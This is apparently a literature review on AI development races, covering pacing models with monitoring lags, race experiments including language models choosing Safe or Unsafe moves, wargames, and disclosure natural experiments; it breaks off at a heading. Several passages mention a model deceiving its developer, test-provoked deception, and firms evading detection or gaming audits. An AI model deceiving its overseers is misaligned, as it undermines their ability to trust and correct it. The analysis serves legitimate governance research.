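AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. Rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, which is also when its profits and danger begin. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can therefore race for L time units before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival races from then on.

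Pacing survives if this head start is worth less than continued cooperation. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard, pacing is worth 0.4 per unit of current profit. The paper's general formula for the value of cheating reduces to

1/(1.5 + λ) − 0.5 × exp[−(1.5 + λ)L] / [(1.5 + λ)(2 + λ)].

With no lag this equals 1/(2 + λ), the value of an open race. As the lag grows it rises toward 1/(1.5 + λ), the value of racing against a rival that never finds out. Setting the formula equal to 0.4 gives the longest tolerable lag, L\*:

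L\* = −ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)] / (1.5 + λ).

The values below come from that formula and do not appear in the paper.

| Hazard, λ | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None; pacing fails even with instant observation |
| 0.6 | 0.09 time units |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

These time units do not correspond to months or years, so the lag is better compared with the average time until disaster in a race, which is 1/λ. Pacing can be sustained with a lag of up to about a fifth of that time at a hazard of 0.75, and a little over half at 0.9. With the longest such lag at a hazard of 0.75, a cheating firm's head start would make its profits 14 percent higher, until disaster occurred, than if neither firm had a lead in the race.

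Transparency can make the difference only in the middle of the table. Below a hazard of 0.5, even instant detection of a rival's departure cannot sustain pacing, because each firm prefers an open race to a mutual slowdown. At 1.0 or above, firms can pace without transparency, because each prefers to stay on the threshold even if it never checks on its rival. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every positive lag, so a shorter lag can make pacing possible but cannot ensure it.

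New York's law leaves a monitoring lag much like the one in this model. Because the state will keep reports on internal use confidential, rivals will learn about a model at roughly the time they can start using it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator embedded in the company, such as the research organization METR, could shorten the lag by tracking internal progress. In their model, this works because rivals learn what the evaluator sees. An evaluator who reported only to the company's board or to the state would not shorten the lag between competitors.

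This version of the model assumes that AI systems are harmless until their developer deploys them. If they were dangerous before deployment, a firm racing in secret would face more risk itself, which would make cheating less attractive. But the firm would also expose its rival to a danger that the rival could not see or respond to.

The tolerable lag may also change over time. In the two-state model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), growing computing power steadily shortens the time left to answer a secret advance, so cooperation in the main example is sustainable only through month 18.9.

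### When firms choose what to reveal

A company can often decide when to announce a result, so its silence is hard to interpret. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, study this choice in a research race with no risk of disaster. Two firms work on a two-stage project, and neither knows whether the first stage can be solved. A firm that solves it can disclose the solution and collect a reward, but its rival can then start on the second stage too. If the firm keeps the solution secret, it can work on the second stage alone, but the rival may also solve the first and claim half the reward.

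In the model's only symmetric equilibrium, firms disclose a first-stage success that comes early and conceal one that comes later. Early on, a firm gains little by hiding its solution, because the rival will keep working for a long time anyway. After a long period without good news, the rival is close to concluding that the problem is impossible, so a firm that succeeds at that point stays quiet in the hope that its rival will give up.

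This pattern depends on the rewards. Song and Zhao contrast their result with another model, in which a solution becomes more valuable as its owner refines it, and firms disclose results only once they are mature. They also review research on patent races in which firms publish to signal strength and drive competitors out. In all these cases firms disclose when it benefits them, so a rival cannot safely assume that nothing has happened just because nothing has been announced.

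Pacing depends on developers being able to infer whether a rival has sped up. A developer that has secretly sped up has an incentive to look like one that has not, so voluntary announcements offer little assurance of restraint. Mandatory reports on a fixed schedule offer more, even if they contain nothing new, provided someone can check that they are complete.

### A race that audits do not slow

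*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, estimates how much competition speeds up development. In its model, three AI companies go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

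The racing companies each spend 50 percent of their computing power on this research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would cut the share to 0.06 percent, lengthen the time to finish to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 percent. The companies would still finish with so small a share because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months.

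The gap is so wide because a racing company counts little of the danger it creates and gains a lot from speed. It accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, whereas the companies acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 points. Of the 8.3 points, 7.5 come from competition for the prize, 0.5 comes from each company ignoring the danger to the others, and the rest comes from ordinary discounting of the future.

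#### Publishing every finding at once

In this model, companies slow to the coordinated pace if each publishes all its capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, so speed no longer improves its chance of winning the prize. Each company's research also advances their shared frontier, so the company has to weigh all the added danger against its own gain from finishing sooner. This is the extreme case of the copying discussed earlier.

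Gan presents this as an ideal case. Delaying publication or keeping some research private would give the discoverer a head start and restore part of the race. Foreign rivals could use the findings without joining the arrangement. The companies' payoffs also exclude revenue from customers, so the model does not account for the possibility that companies would invest less if they had to give away every discovery. No current disclosure law comes close to requiring this much disclosure, and a law that revealed only some methods after a delay would not have the same effect.

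#### Audits and the White House Accord

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, whose audits cover safety controls but let each company choose its speed. A company that passes its audit still gains as much from arriving first, so the race does not slow. Audits can still lower the risk if they lead companies to do more safety work. Raising the share of computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent at every company cuts the risk from 75 to 53.6 percent. The companies use part of the added safety to go faster, raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

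A voluntary limit at one company would also achieve much less than a common rule. If one of the three cut its research to 0.06 percent, the others would slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall only to 57 percent.

The conclusion about audits follows largely from how the model is built. Each company chooses a single research share for the whole period and never reacts to what it learns about the others, so an audit showing that one company was holding back could not lead its rivals to do the same. The model supports the narrow claim that safety audits alone do not remove the reward for speed. It cannot show whether audits would help companies keep to an agreed speed limit. Gan notes that a company would still benefit from a secret advance under a common rule, so detecting such advances remains a separate problem.

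#### How much rests on assumptions

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusts the value of a head start until racing companies choose a research share of 50 percent. The 69 months follow from these and other assumptions about computing power, safety research and the size of the prize.

Some conclusions hold under other inputs. If racing companies take 36 months, companies under the common rule take 84. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule still cuts it to 3.8 percent, and the period lasts about 48 months, as calculated from the paper's formula. The claim that competition for the prize causes most of the added risk is less secure. On average across the two ways of separating the causes, this competition accounts for 65 percent of the added risk when the full-speed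 chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, but only 44 percent when it is 25 percent.

Below about 11.8 percent, the explanation fails. Impatience and each company's disregard for the danger to the others would then alone make companies race faster than the model assumes, even if speed did not affect who won the prize. Surveys of AI researchers cited in the paper put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys did not cover a takeoff as fast as this one, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that the choice of 75 percent matters.

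The period is also shorter with more competitors, falling from 27.7 months with two racing companies to 14.6 with four or five. In a separate model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms expect to profit from reaching artificial general intelligence only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they race even though they expect to lose by reaching it, so every firm might prefer a joint halt. Visible compliance would be most useful then, but also hardest to organize, because more firms would have to watch one another.

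### Relative position and compliance

One-shot models and models of races over time differ most in what they predict for level competitors. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, two teams that know they are level take no precautions unless their enmity is zero. In the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh, the leader waits for its rival to draw level, and then both slow down together. Competitors have the same knowledge of who is ahead in both models, but a team that overtakes in the first has already won, while a firm that pulls ahead in the second provokes a response that takes away much of its gain.

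The effect of capability information therefore depends on whether developers have agreed on a limit. If they have, they can use a report of a rival's progress to check whether the rival has kept to it. Without a limit, the report shows them only how far ahead or behind they are, which can lead them to take more risks.

Developers may be able to comply with a limit without revealing much about their capabilities. When news is delayed in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns only that its rival has stopped, not when or at what level, but this is enough to sustain restraint if the delay is short. An auditor could confirm that a developer had stayed within an agreed limit without publishing its test results, which would reassure rivals and avoid much of the danger in the one-shot models. But the paper does not fully test this idea, because its two firms develop at the same known speed and so each already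 has a good idea of how advanced the other is. Firms that started out unsure of each other's position might not trust a bare confirmation, or might read too much into it.

Current rules provide neither half of such an arrangement. The state laws and the accord set no limit on speed, and the Illinois audits will be only yearly. Published capability results mostly show rivals how they compare with one another, a situation the one-shot models describe better.

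## Experiments and simulation games

The models in the last two sections assume that competitors work out their best move. Laboratory experiments can test how people behave when they face a similar choice, although the participants play for a few pounds and do not run AI companies. Simulation games are much less controlled, but they let players lie, spy and break agreements.

### A race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each to run a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player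 with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Players also earned a few points each round. Two Safe players earned 1 each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one played Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore always earned a player more in the short run. At the end, however, the winner (or both players, in a tie) could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, a risk the loser did not face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

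The table shows one player's expected points in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules, and participants' average share of Unsafe choices from the second round onward.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

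In the game, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, any lead is enough to win the whole prize, so a player can win with a single Unsafe move at little risk. If both players keep trying to get ahead this way, they can end up with far less than if both had stayed Safe. Participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time when the maximum risk was 90 percent.

### Failed predictions and later findings

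Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected participants to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played.

The researchers then added the 10 percent group, whose members played Unsafe more often. But the groups took part at different times and differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. Once the analysis controls for nationality and other personal characteristics, the difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant.

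The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, so the findings are more likely to reflect chance. The analyses cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The best predictor of a player's next move was the rival's previous move. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move is 0.607. For a player who had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were therefore about 1.8 times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe. For example, if the chance of playing Unsafe was 50 percent after a rival's Safe move, it would be about 65 percent after an Unsafe one.

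The preregistered type of regression gives a coefficient of only 0.282, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). It allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, so part of the larger figure may reflect differences between pairs. But the smaller figure could be too low, because two players who influence each other throughout a race also look like an unusually safe or unsafe pair.

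The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each additional step a player was ahead was associated with 26 percent lower odds of playing Unsafe next (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). This result is no longer statistically significant if the regression omits players' first-round choices. After any other combination of moves, the paper's coefficients imply that the effect nearly disappears or reverses. Players who had just played Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to repeat it when they were ahead.

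Two features of the game make these results hard to interpret. First, players get ahead by playing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to play that way from the start. Second, losers face no setback, so a player with no hope of catching up can collect the extra points from Unsafe moves at no risk. A real developer that fell behind and cut corners on safety could still cause a disaster.

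### Effort in patent races

Older experiments on patent races measure how much competitors invest, not how careful they are. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's theory of races with several stages. The gap between competitors mostly did not affect investment in the way the theory predicted, and leaders invested no more than followers who were fairly close behind. The working-paper version concludes that the evidence gives the theory only limited support.

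In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) varied whether players started tied, ahead or behind, and how far they were from the target. Tied players invested most on average, leaders less and followers least. The result for tied players fits the one-shot models, in which close rivals compete hardest.

Followers in this experiment invested less, while Fernández Domingos and Han report that followers took more risks. The findings are compatible because a follower that loses still pays for its investment but pays nothing for its Unsafe moves. A developer that learned it was far behind might similarly spend less on the race but take more risks with safety. Disclosure that revealed a wide gap could then slow a race without making it safer.

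Kassab and Xie also let knowledge spill over between competitors. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports that players invested more after a round with a spillover. If AI developers respond the same way, publishing information about methods would give followers both a shortcut and a reason to spend more. That would work against the possibility, raised earlier, that companies rush less when they expect rivals to copy them.

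### What a test of disclosure would need

Everyone in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could see the rival's last move, points, accumulated risk and progress. Kassab and Xie also gave their players complete information. Such studies can show how people respond to what they see, but they can't measure the effect of disclosure without a comparison group of players who can't see their rivals.

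The responses to a rival's last move suggest why disclosure could make a race either safer or more dangerous. If these responses are real, people who see a rival play Safe tend to play Safe themselves, as pacing requires, and people who see a rival play Unsafe tend to play Unsafe. People who could not see the move would have to guess, and might assume it was Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that transparency could reduce the pressure to match unsafe behavior, but they leave testing this to later experiments.

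They also cite a 2012 study by Genakos and Pagliero on interim rank and risk-taking in tournaments as evidence that relative standing matters. Such evidence shows whether rank affects competitors, but not whether they would behave more safely if organizers kept the standings secret. Testing that would require comparing contests that announce interim results with otherwise identical contests that do not.

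In an AI race game, researchers could randomly assign pairs of players to see nothing about their rival, only its progress, only its safety choices, or both. The existing game would first need to be changed, because a rival's progress reveals its safety choices. For example, a rival with six steps after five rounds must have played Unsafe exactly twice. If luck also affected each move, a rival could be ahead without having played Unsafe, and researchers could separate the effect of information about capability from that of information about safety practices.

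Other groups could receive the same news several rounds late, to test the effect of a monitoring lag. Pairs could also agree on a limit and then learn only whether an auditor had found the rival in compliance. A setback should hurt both players, so that the game more closely resembles the AI case.

Such a study would not have to be much larger than Fernández Domingos and Han's, which had 49 to 70 pairs per group. Judging by how much its participants varied, 45 to 90 pairs per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in Unsafe play.

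### Language models in the same game

Researchers could run these variations cheaply if language models played as people do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 sequences of moves from each of seven models with those of 340 human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

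GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 percent, but it responded to events differently. In a statistical model predicting each choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 responded to the maximum risk far more sharply than people did, playing Unsafe almost always when it was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

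The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. When it described the company's executive as risk-seeking rather than risk-averse, each of the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way played Unsafe more often, by 50 to 98 percentage points. Human participants' measured appetite for risk had almost no connection with how they played. A researcher using language models to predict the effect of disclosure could therefore get very different answers by changing a sentence in the prompt.

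It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues report a detailed comprehension test for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. The stronger models may do better, but this test does not show that.

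In races with three to five players, neither of the two OpenAI models tested became steadily more or less safe as the number of competitors increased. This provides little evidence about the formal prediction that races with more competitors are more dangerous, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the prompt length.

Pham and colleagues repeated the original regression on the published human data and got almost the same coefficients, including 0.606 for the rival's last move. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't show that new participants would behave the same way. Both researchers from the original study also worked on this one, so it is not an independent check.

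Pham and colleagues present their results as exploratory and limited to the models, prompts and settings they tested. The results cannot replace evidence about people, and they are even weaker evidence about companies, where investors, customers and regulators influence decisions. They would be more relevant if a company used such a model to make its decisions about speed and safety. The models also saw the rival's earlier moves and progress, so this study has no group in which that information was hidden either.

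### Intelligence Rising

Players can choose secrecy in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the development of advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators observed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, two representing the American and Chinese governments and two representing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

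Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses two policy actions and decides which research to fund, and it can keep either decision secret. All teams commit before learning what the others have done, and the facilitator then decides the results, sometimes by rolling dice. Late in the game, one or more teams often build AI powerful enough to transform society, and another dice roll determines whether each system is safe.

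Most games had 8 to 12 players, including staff of AI companies and think tanks, university students and people in insurance. At least 39 games included someone working or training in AI development or governance. The players were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America. The actions of teams playing Chinese roles may therefore reflect Western ideas about China more than the likely behavior of its government.

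Theft of trained models or secret algorithms was among the most common events. Teams often made public commitments and secretly broke them. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and in those that did, teams often defected. When a team was ready to deploy such a system, the facilitator almost always offered it the chance to delay over safety concerns, and no team accepted.

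Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the companies almost always raced even when all research was public. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing its project. The attacker sometimes learned of the project from public research and sometimes by spying. Disclosing a lead could therefore provoke sabotage, a response that the formal models discussed earlier leave out.

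Secrecy also seemed to cause problems. The facilitators found that building up cyber capabilities was sometimes more destabilizing than building up military forces, perhaps because teams could do it in private, whereas they built up military forces in public. They also suggest that teams can finish a race with very different levels of safety knowledge, partly because publishing safety research might reveal information about capabilities.

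Government teams usually reacted to problems after the companies had created them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that mandatory transparency could play a critical role even if only officials received the information. They also favor rigorous audits, though players rarely prioritized them. In their experience, good outcomes were most likely when players recognized the danger early, built trust over years and then reached agreements with strong verification.

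These observations are weaker evidence than experimental results. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided how players' actions turned out, compared notes as they went and co-wrote the paper. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the account depends on memory. Some of the patterns also follow from the rules, because the designers intended companies to outpace any government that did not act early, and gave every team a score for cyber power and the option of acting in secret.

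The claim about public research has another weakness, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how often races occurred in games where research stayed secret. Races may have been just as common in those games. Facilitators could test this by allowing secret research in a randomly chosen half of their games and requiring publication in the rest, although a few dozen games would reveal only a large difference.

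## Natural experiments with disclosure rules in other industries

The race experiments had no comparison group of players who couldn't see their rivals, but laws in other industries have sometimes created a similar group. When a rule requires some firms to disclose information but not others like them, or takes effect on a fixed date, researchers can estimate the effect of disclosure by comparing the two groups, or the same firms before and after. Economists call this a natural experiment. These firms have far more money at stake than the players in the race experiments did, but they make drugs, food and concrete, so their behavior is evidence about AI developers only by analogy.

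### Earlier publication of patents

Inventors could once keep a US patent application secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on November 29, 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed early publication in a letter to the Senate, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle new inventions. The nearest AI equivalent would be a rule requiring developers to publish their training methods soon after building a model. No current AI law goes that far, though the EU's training summaries and Beyer's federal bill are steps in that direction.

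Many inventors file the same invention in the United States and Europe. Since 1977, the European patent office has published applications after 18 months. In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) matched 316,563 US patents filed between 1998 and 2003 with their European counterparts. They compared how often later patents cited each version before and after the American rule changed. Citations are a rough measure of whether other inventors are using an idea.

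After the change, US patents received 14.7 percent more citations over ten years, relative to their twins, and took 25 to 29 percent less time to collect their first few. The increase was only 5.7 percent over five years, and over three years citations fell. Companies' citations of their own earlier patents showed no consistent rise, which supports the idea that publication spread knowledge between companies. The working paper estimates the average speedup at about two years, and the journal version, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), at about 1.5.

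Competitors seem to have used this information more to build on one another's work than to duplicate it. Overlap with later patents rose by about 12 percent among moderately similar patents and fell by about 2 percent among the most similar. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications, perhaps because they learned sooner when someone else had made the same invention first.

The laureates' fear that invention would decline was not borne out. Listed companies whose patents were published about 16 months earlier, a typical difference between companies, increased their research spending by about 4 percent. Hegde and colleagues calculate that the research tax credit would have had to rise by at least six percentage points to have the same effect. This is the least secure of their findings, because it compares companies in fields where the patent office was slow with those in fields where it was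 fast, during years that included the dot-com crash. Spending followed similar trends in both groups before the law, but the results for one of the two spending measures depend on which companies are in the sample.

These effects, which economists would normally welcome, would be mixed in a race between AI developers. Less duplication frees researchers and computing power for other work, and wider use of each discovery speeds up the whole field. If safety research did not speed up as well, the field would become more dangerous.

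Early publication by the US patent office made a difference even though the European twins were already public. The time to a first citation fell by 20 percent for inventions with European twins and by 37 percent for those with twins in Japan, where the patent office publishes in Japanese. AI companies already published much of what the state laws now require, but this result suggests that putting the information in a standard place could still help rivals find and use it.

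#### What patents protect

Patent publication comes with legal rights that AI disclosure laws don't provide. Once a patent is granted, the inventor can exclude competitors. The inventor can also claim royalties from anyone who used the invention between publication and grant, as long as the claims stayed substantially the same. A developer forced to publish an unpatented training method would have neither right. It would lose more from being copied, so the rise in research spending might not carry over to AI.

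Inventors could also opt out of early publication if they gave up patent protection abroad. On average 8.6 percent did so, but in some fields up to 25 percent did. Publication spread knowledge most in the fields with the most opt-outs, where inventors presumably valued secrecy most. The same may be true in AI, where the methods a developer most wants to hide are probably the ones that would help a rival most.

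Two other studies suggest that a general publication rule reveals the most about important discoveries. *Forced Out of the Closet*, which uses US patents from 1976 to 1996, finds that major inventions take longest to get through the patent office, so a fixed deadline brings their publication forward the most. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) links drug candidates to chemically similar drugs that companies developed later, and finds that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successes. By analogy, a disclosure about a new training method would help followers more than a report that a developer had enlarged a familiar kind of model.

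Even an 18-month deadline would be slow for an AI race, since the racing companies in Gan's model complete the whole takeoff period in 18 months.

### How drug developers use news of a rival's failure

AI incident reports will mostly contain bad news. Drug companies regularly receive bad news too, because trials often fail and investors and competitors follow the results closely.

*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) measured how often drug companies dropped their own projects after a competitor dropped one. It covered projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works.

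| The competitor's failed project | Change in the rate at which others dropped their projects |
|---|---|
| Same market, same technology | More than doubled |
| Different market, same technology | Rose 18% |
| Same market, different technology | No change on average |

When a similar drug fails, a company loses a competitor but also learns that the approach may not work. The second effect was larger. Two companies might have dropped similar projects independently because both drugs were poor, but Krieger found similar results for projects less exposed to this problem. He estimates that learning from other companies' failures redirected over two billion dollars of research spending, and that without it companies would have run 1,683 more quarters of phase II trials, or 3.7 percent more.

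Krieger studied the timing of news, not a law requiring companies to report trial results. His evidence shows how competitors use such news once they have it. With a reporting law, competitors would learn more, or learn it sooner, only where companies would otherwise have kept a failure quiet or revealed it late.

A published report that a training method had produced a model that deceived its developer might lead other AI developers to abandon the method. That would make development safer without any agreement to slow down, and the developer would not have to reveal how close it was to winning the race. But Krieger finds that projects in the final stage of trials responded less to competitors' failures. An AI developer close to a release might likewise continue, even though its model could be the most dangerous one.

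When more competitors used the same technology, companies also seemed more willing to test drugs that were likely to fail, since they could learn from those competitors' results and quit early. In drug trials, this mainly puts money at risk. An AI developer that expected to learn from others' accidents in the same way might take more chances.

Competition also affected how companies responded to rivals' failures that had no bearing on their own technology. In markets with few competitors, such a failure made the remaining companies less likely to quit, presumably because the market had become easier to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival's exit makes the remaining firm more likely to quit, because it can end a danger by stopping too, whereas a drug company only gains an opening in the market. A pause at one AI company would spread only if its rivals believed it had stopped because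 of a danger they share. If they thought it had run into trouble of its own, they might speed up.

### European financial reports and proprietary cost

Financial statements show which products and markets are profitable, and in the European Union they come with a management report that discusses risks, research and strategy. EU rules require all limited-liability companies to publish financial statements, but countries can let smaller private firms publish only an abridged balance sheet. Each country sets its own size limits, so firms of the same size must report fully in one country and not in another.

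*Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019, revised 2025) used these differences to compare industries in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018. It applied each country's limits to the same Europe-wide distribution of firm sizes, so its measure of exposure depends on the limits and the type of industry, not on whether firms in that country happened to be large. The table gives its estimates for an industry in which an extra 10 percent of firms must report fully.

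| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of firms that innovate | Down 1.8 percentage points, or 5% of the average share |
| Firms with innovations new to their market | Down 6% |
| Firms with innovations new to their country | Down 10% |
| Innovation spending at the average firm | Down 16% |
| Total innovation spending in the industry | No significant change |

The figures for more novel innovations are less precise. The spending average gives a given percentage change the same weight at small and large firms, so it could fall while total spending held steady if many small firms spent less and a few large ones spent more.

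Breuer and colleagues also find direct signs of proprietary cost. Profit margins and sales of products new to the market both fell where reporting was more extensive. Firms developed fewer innovations of their own, while imitation did not decline. Reporting made it easier to raise money, but not by enough to make up for the losses.

Other firms gained from the information. The share of innovating firms fell by 1.8 percentage points, or by 2.3 points after allowing for the reports of competitors, suppliers and customers. On that comparison, what firms learned from others offset about a fifth of the harm from their own reporting.

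Germany provides a second test. It had the same reporting rule but did not enforce it until the law changed in 2007. After enforcement began, innovation fell in local markets with more limited-liability companies, relative to markets with fewer. Total spending fell there too, mainly in niche markets with only one or two firms. These firms may have lost the most because larger companies elsewhere could learn from financial reports that the niche was profitable.

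These findings seem to conflict with the rise in research after early patent publication, perhaps because the two studies cover different firms. Hegde and colleagues' spending figures come from publicly listed companies, and in Europe large firms also fared better than small ones. Patent holders also receive legal protection in return for disclosure, unlike firms that publish their accounts.

Large AI developers might not fare as well under disclosure rules as large European firms did. The largest firms reported in every European country, so differences between countries mostly concerned smaller firms. Breuer and colleagues caution that innovation may have shifted to large firms for this reason, and not because large firms cope better with disclosure. The American AI laws instead put their heaviest duties on the largest developers. If firms that newly have to disclose generally lose ground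 to those that don't, the leading developers would lose ground to smaller or foreign followers. That would narrow the gap and make close finishes more likely, although financial statements and AI safety reports reveal very different information.

The study's own innovation data came from confidential surveys that firms returned to statistical offices and research centers. Competitors would not see the answers, so firms had little reason to distort them. Governments can collect detailed information about research in the same way without causing the harm that the study measures.

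### Restaurant grades and the limits of the evidence

Supporters of public disclosure often cite restaurant hygiene grades as proof that it makes companies safer. Los Angeles County introduced them in January 1998, and restaurants posted their letter grades on cards where customers could see them. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since introduced restaurant grades.

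Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the original five years of hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. They found that Southern California had a severe salmonella outbreak in the years before the grades were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since about 1994, so part of the apparent effect of the grades in the original comparison was recovery from the outbreak. They found the same apparent benefit when they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading policies.

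They also found that the original statistical model, which compared foodborne illnesses with other digestive disorders, wrongly assumed that both followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. One was falling and the other was rising. With Southern California as the comparison, the original model gives a fall of about 24 percent in Los Angeles. Letting the two trends differ turns this into a rise of about 2 percent, which is effectively zero.

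In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions did fall relative to the rest of California. They acknowledged that the fall is pronounced compared with central and northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. The southern comparison seems more informative because those counties went through the same outbreak. It could hide a real benefit if grades in Los Angeles also improved kitchens in neighboring counties, but this would not explain why admissions began falling four years before grading began.

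Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, but later evidence from San Francisco supports the idea that customers respond to the scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project in which the review site Yelp displayed the city's hygiene scores. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive a second one.

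Restaurant customers see a simple, standardized score when they are deciding where to eat, and they can easily go somewhere else. AI companies' safety frameworks are long documents that each company writes in its own terms, so customers can't rank them at a glance. Business customers could still use them when choosing a supplier, but many of the people at risk from a catastrophe are not customers and have no purchase to withhold. Governments might be a more effective audience, since they can act on the public's behalf.

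Ho and colleagues review research finding that other kinds of report cards have had modest effects. Nursing-home ratings led patients to choose better homes, but only slightly. Grades given to schools affected nearby house prices at first, but the effect faded as the grades fluctuated from year to year.

The restaurant dispute also suggests that AI disclosure laws will be hard to judge by their results. Ho and colleagues discovered the problem while planning a randomized trial of grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. Hospital admissions fluctuated so much that even a 20 percent drop would have been hard to detect. AI catastrophes are far rarer than food poisoning, so governments are unlikely to learn from accident counts whether disclosure has made development safer. They will have to rely on indirect measures, such as test results and reported safeguards, which companies can influence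 more easily.

### Gaming a published measure

A hospital can lower its published death rate by improving care or by declining to operate on the sickest patients. In a 2003 study that Ho and colleagues cite, Dranove and coauthors concluded that report cards on heart surgery left society worse off because hospitals became more selective about patients. The information was public, comparable and important to patients, but hospitals controlled which cases it covered.

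AI developers similarly decide, within legal limits, how hard to search for dangerous capabilities and which tests to run. New York's incident rule excludes deception that a test provoked, which protects companies that test aggressively. But a company that monitored its models less closely in ordinary use would still have fewer incidents to report.

Hospitals improved their figures by avoiding difficult patients. An AI developer worried about a bad audit result could similarly improve its compliance record by promising less in its framework, and audits like those in Illinois do not entirely prevent this. A common minimum standard would limit the problem, as would having auditors report how demanding each framework is.

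Inconsistent inspectors are another weakness. Earlier research by Ho found that restaurant scores in New York varied so much between inspectors that the grades were unreliable. AI auditors without shared methods could have the same problem, and a developer could then look for the most lenient auditor.

### Concrete prices in Denmark

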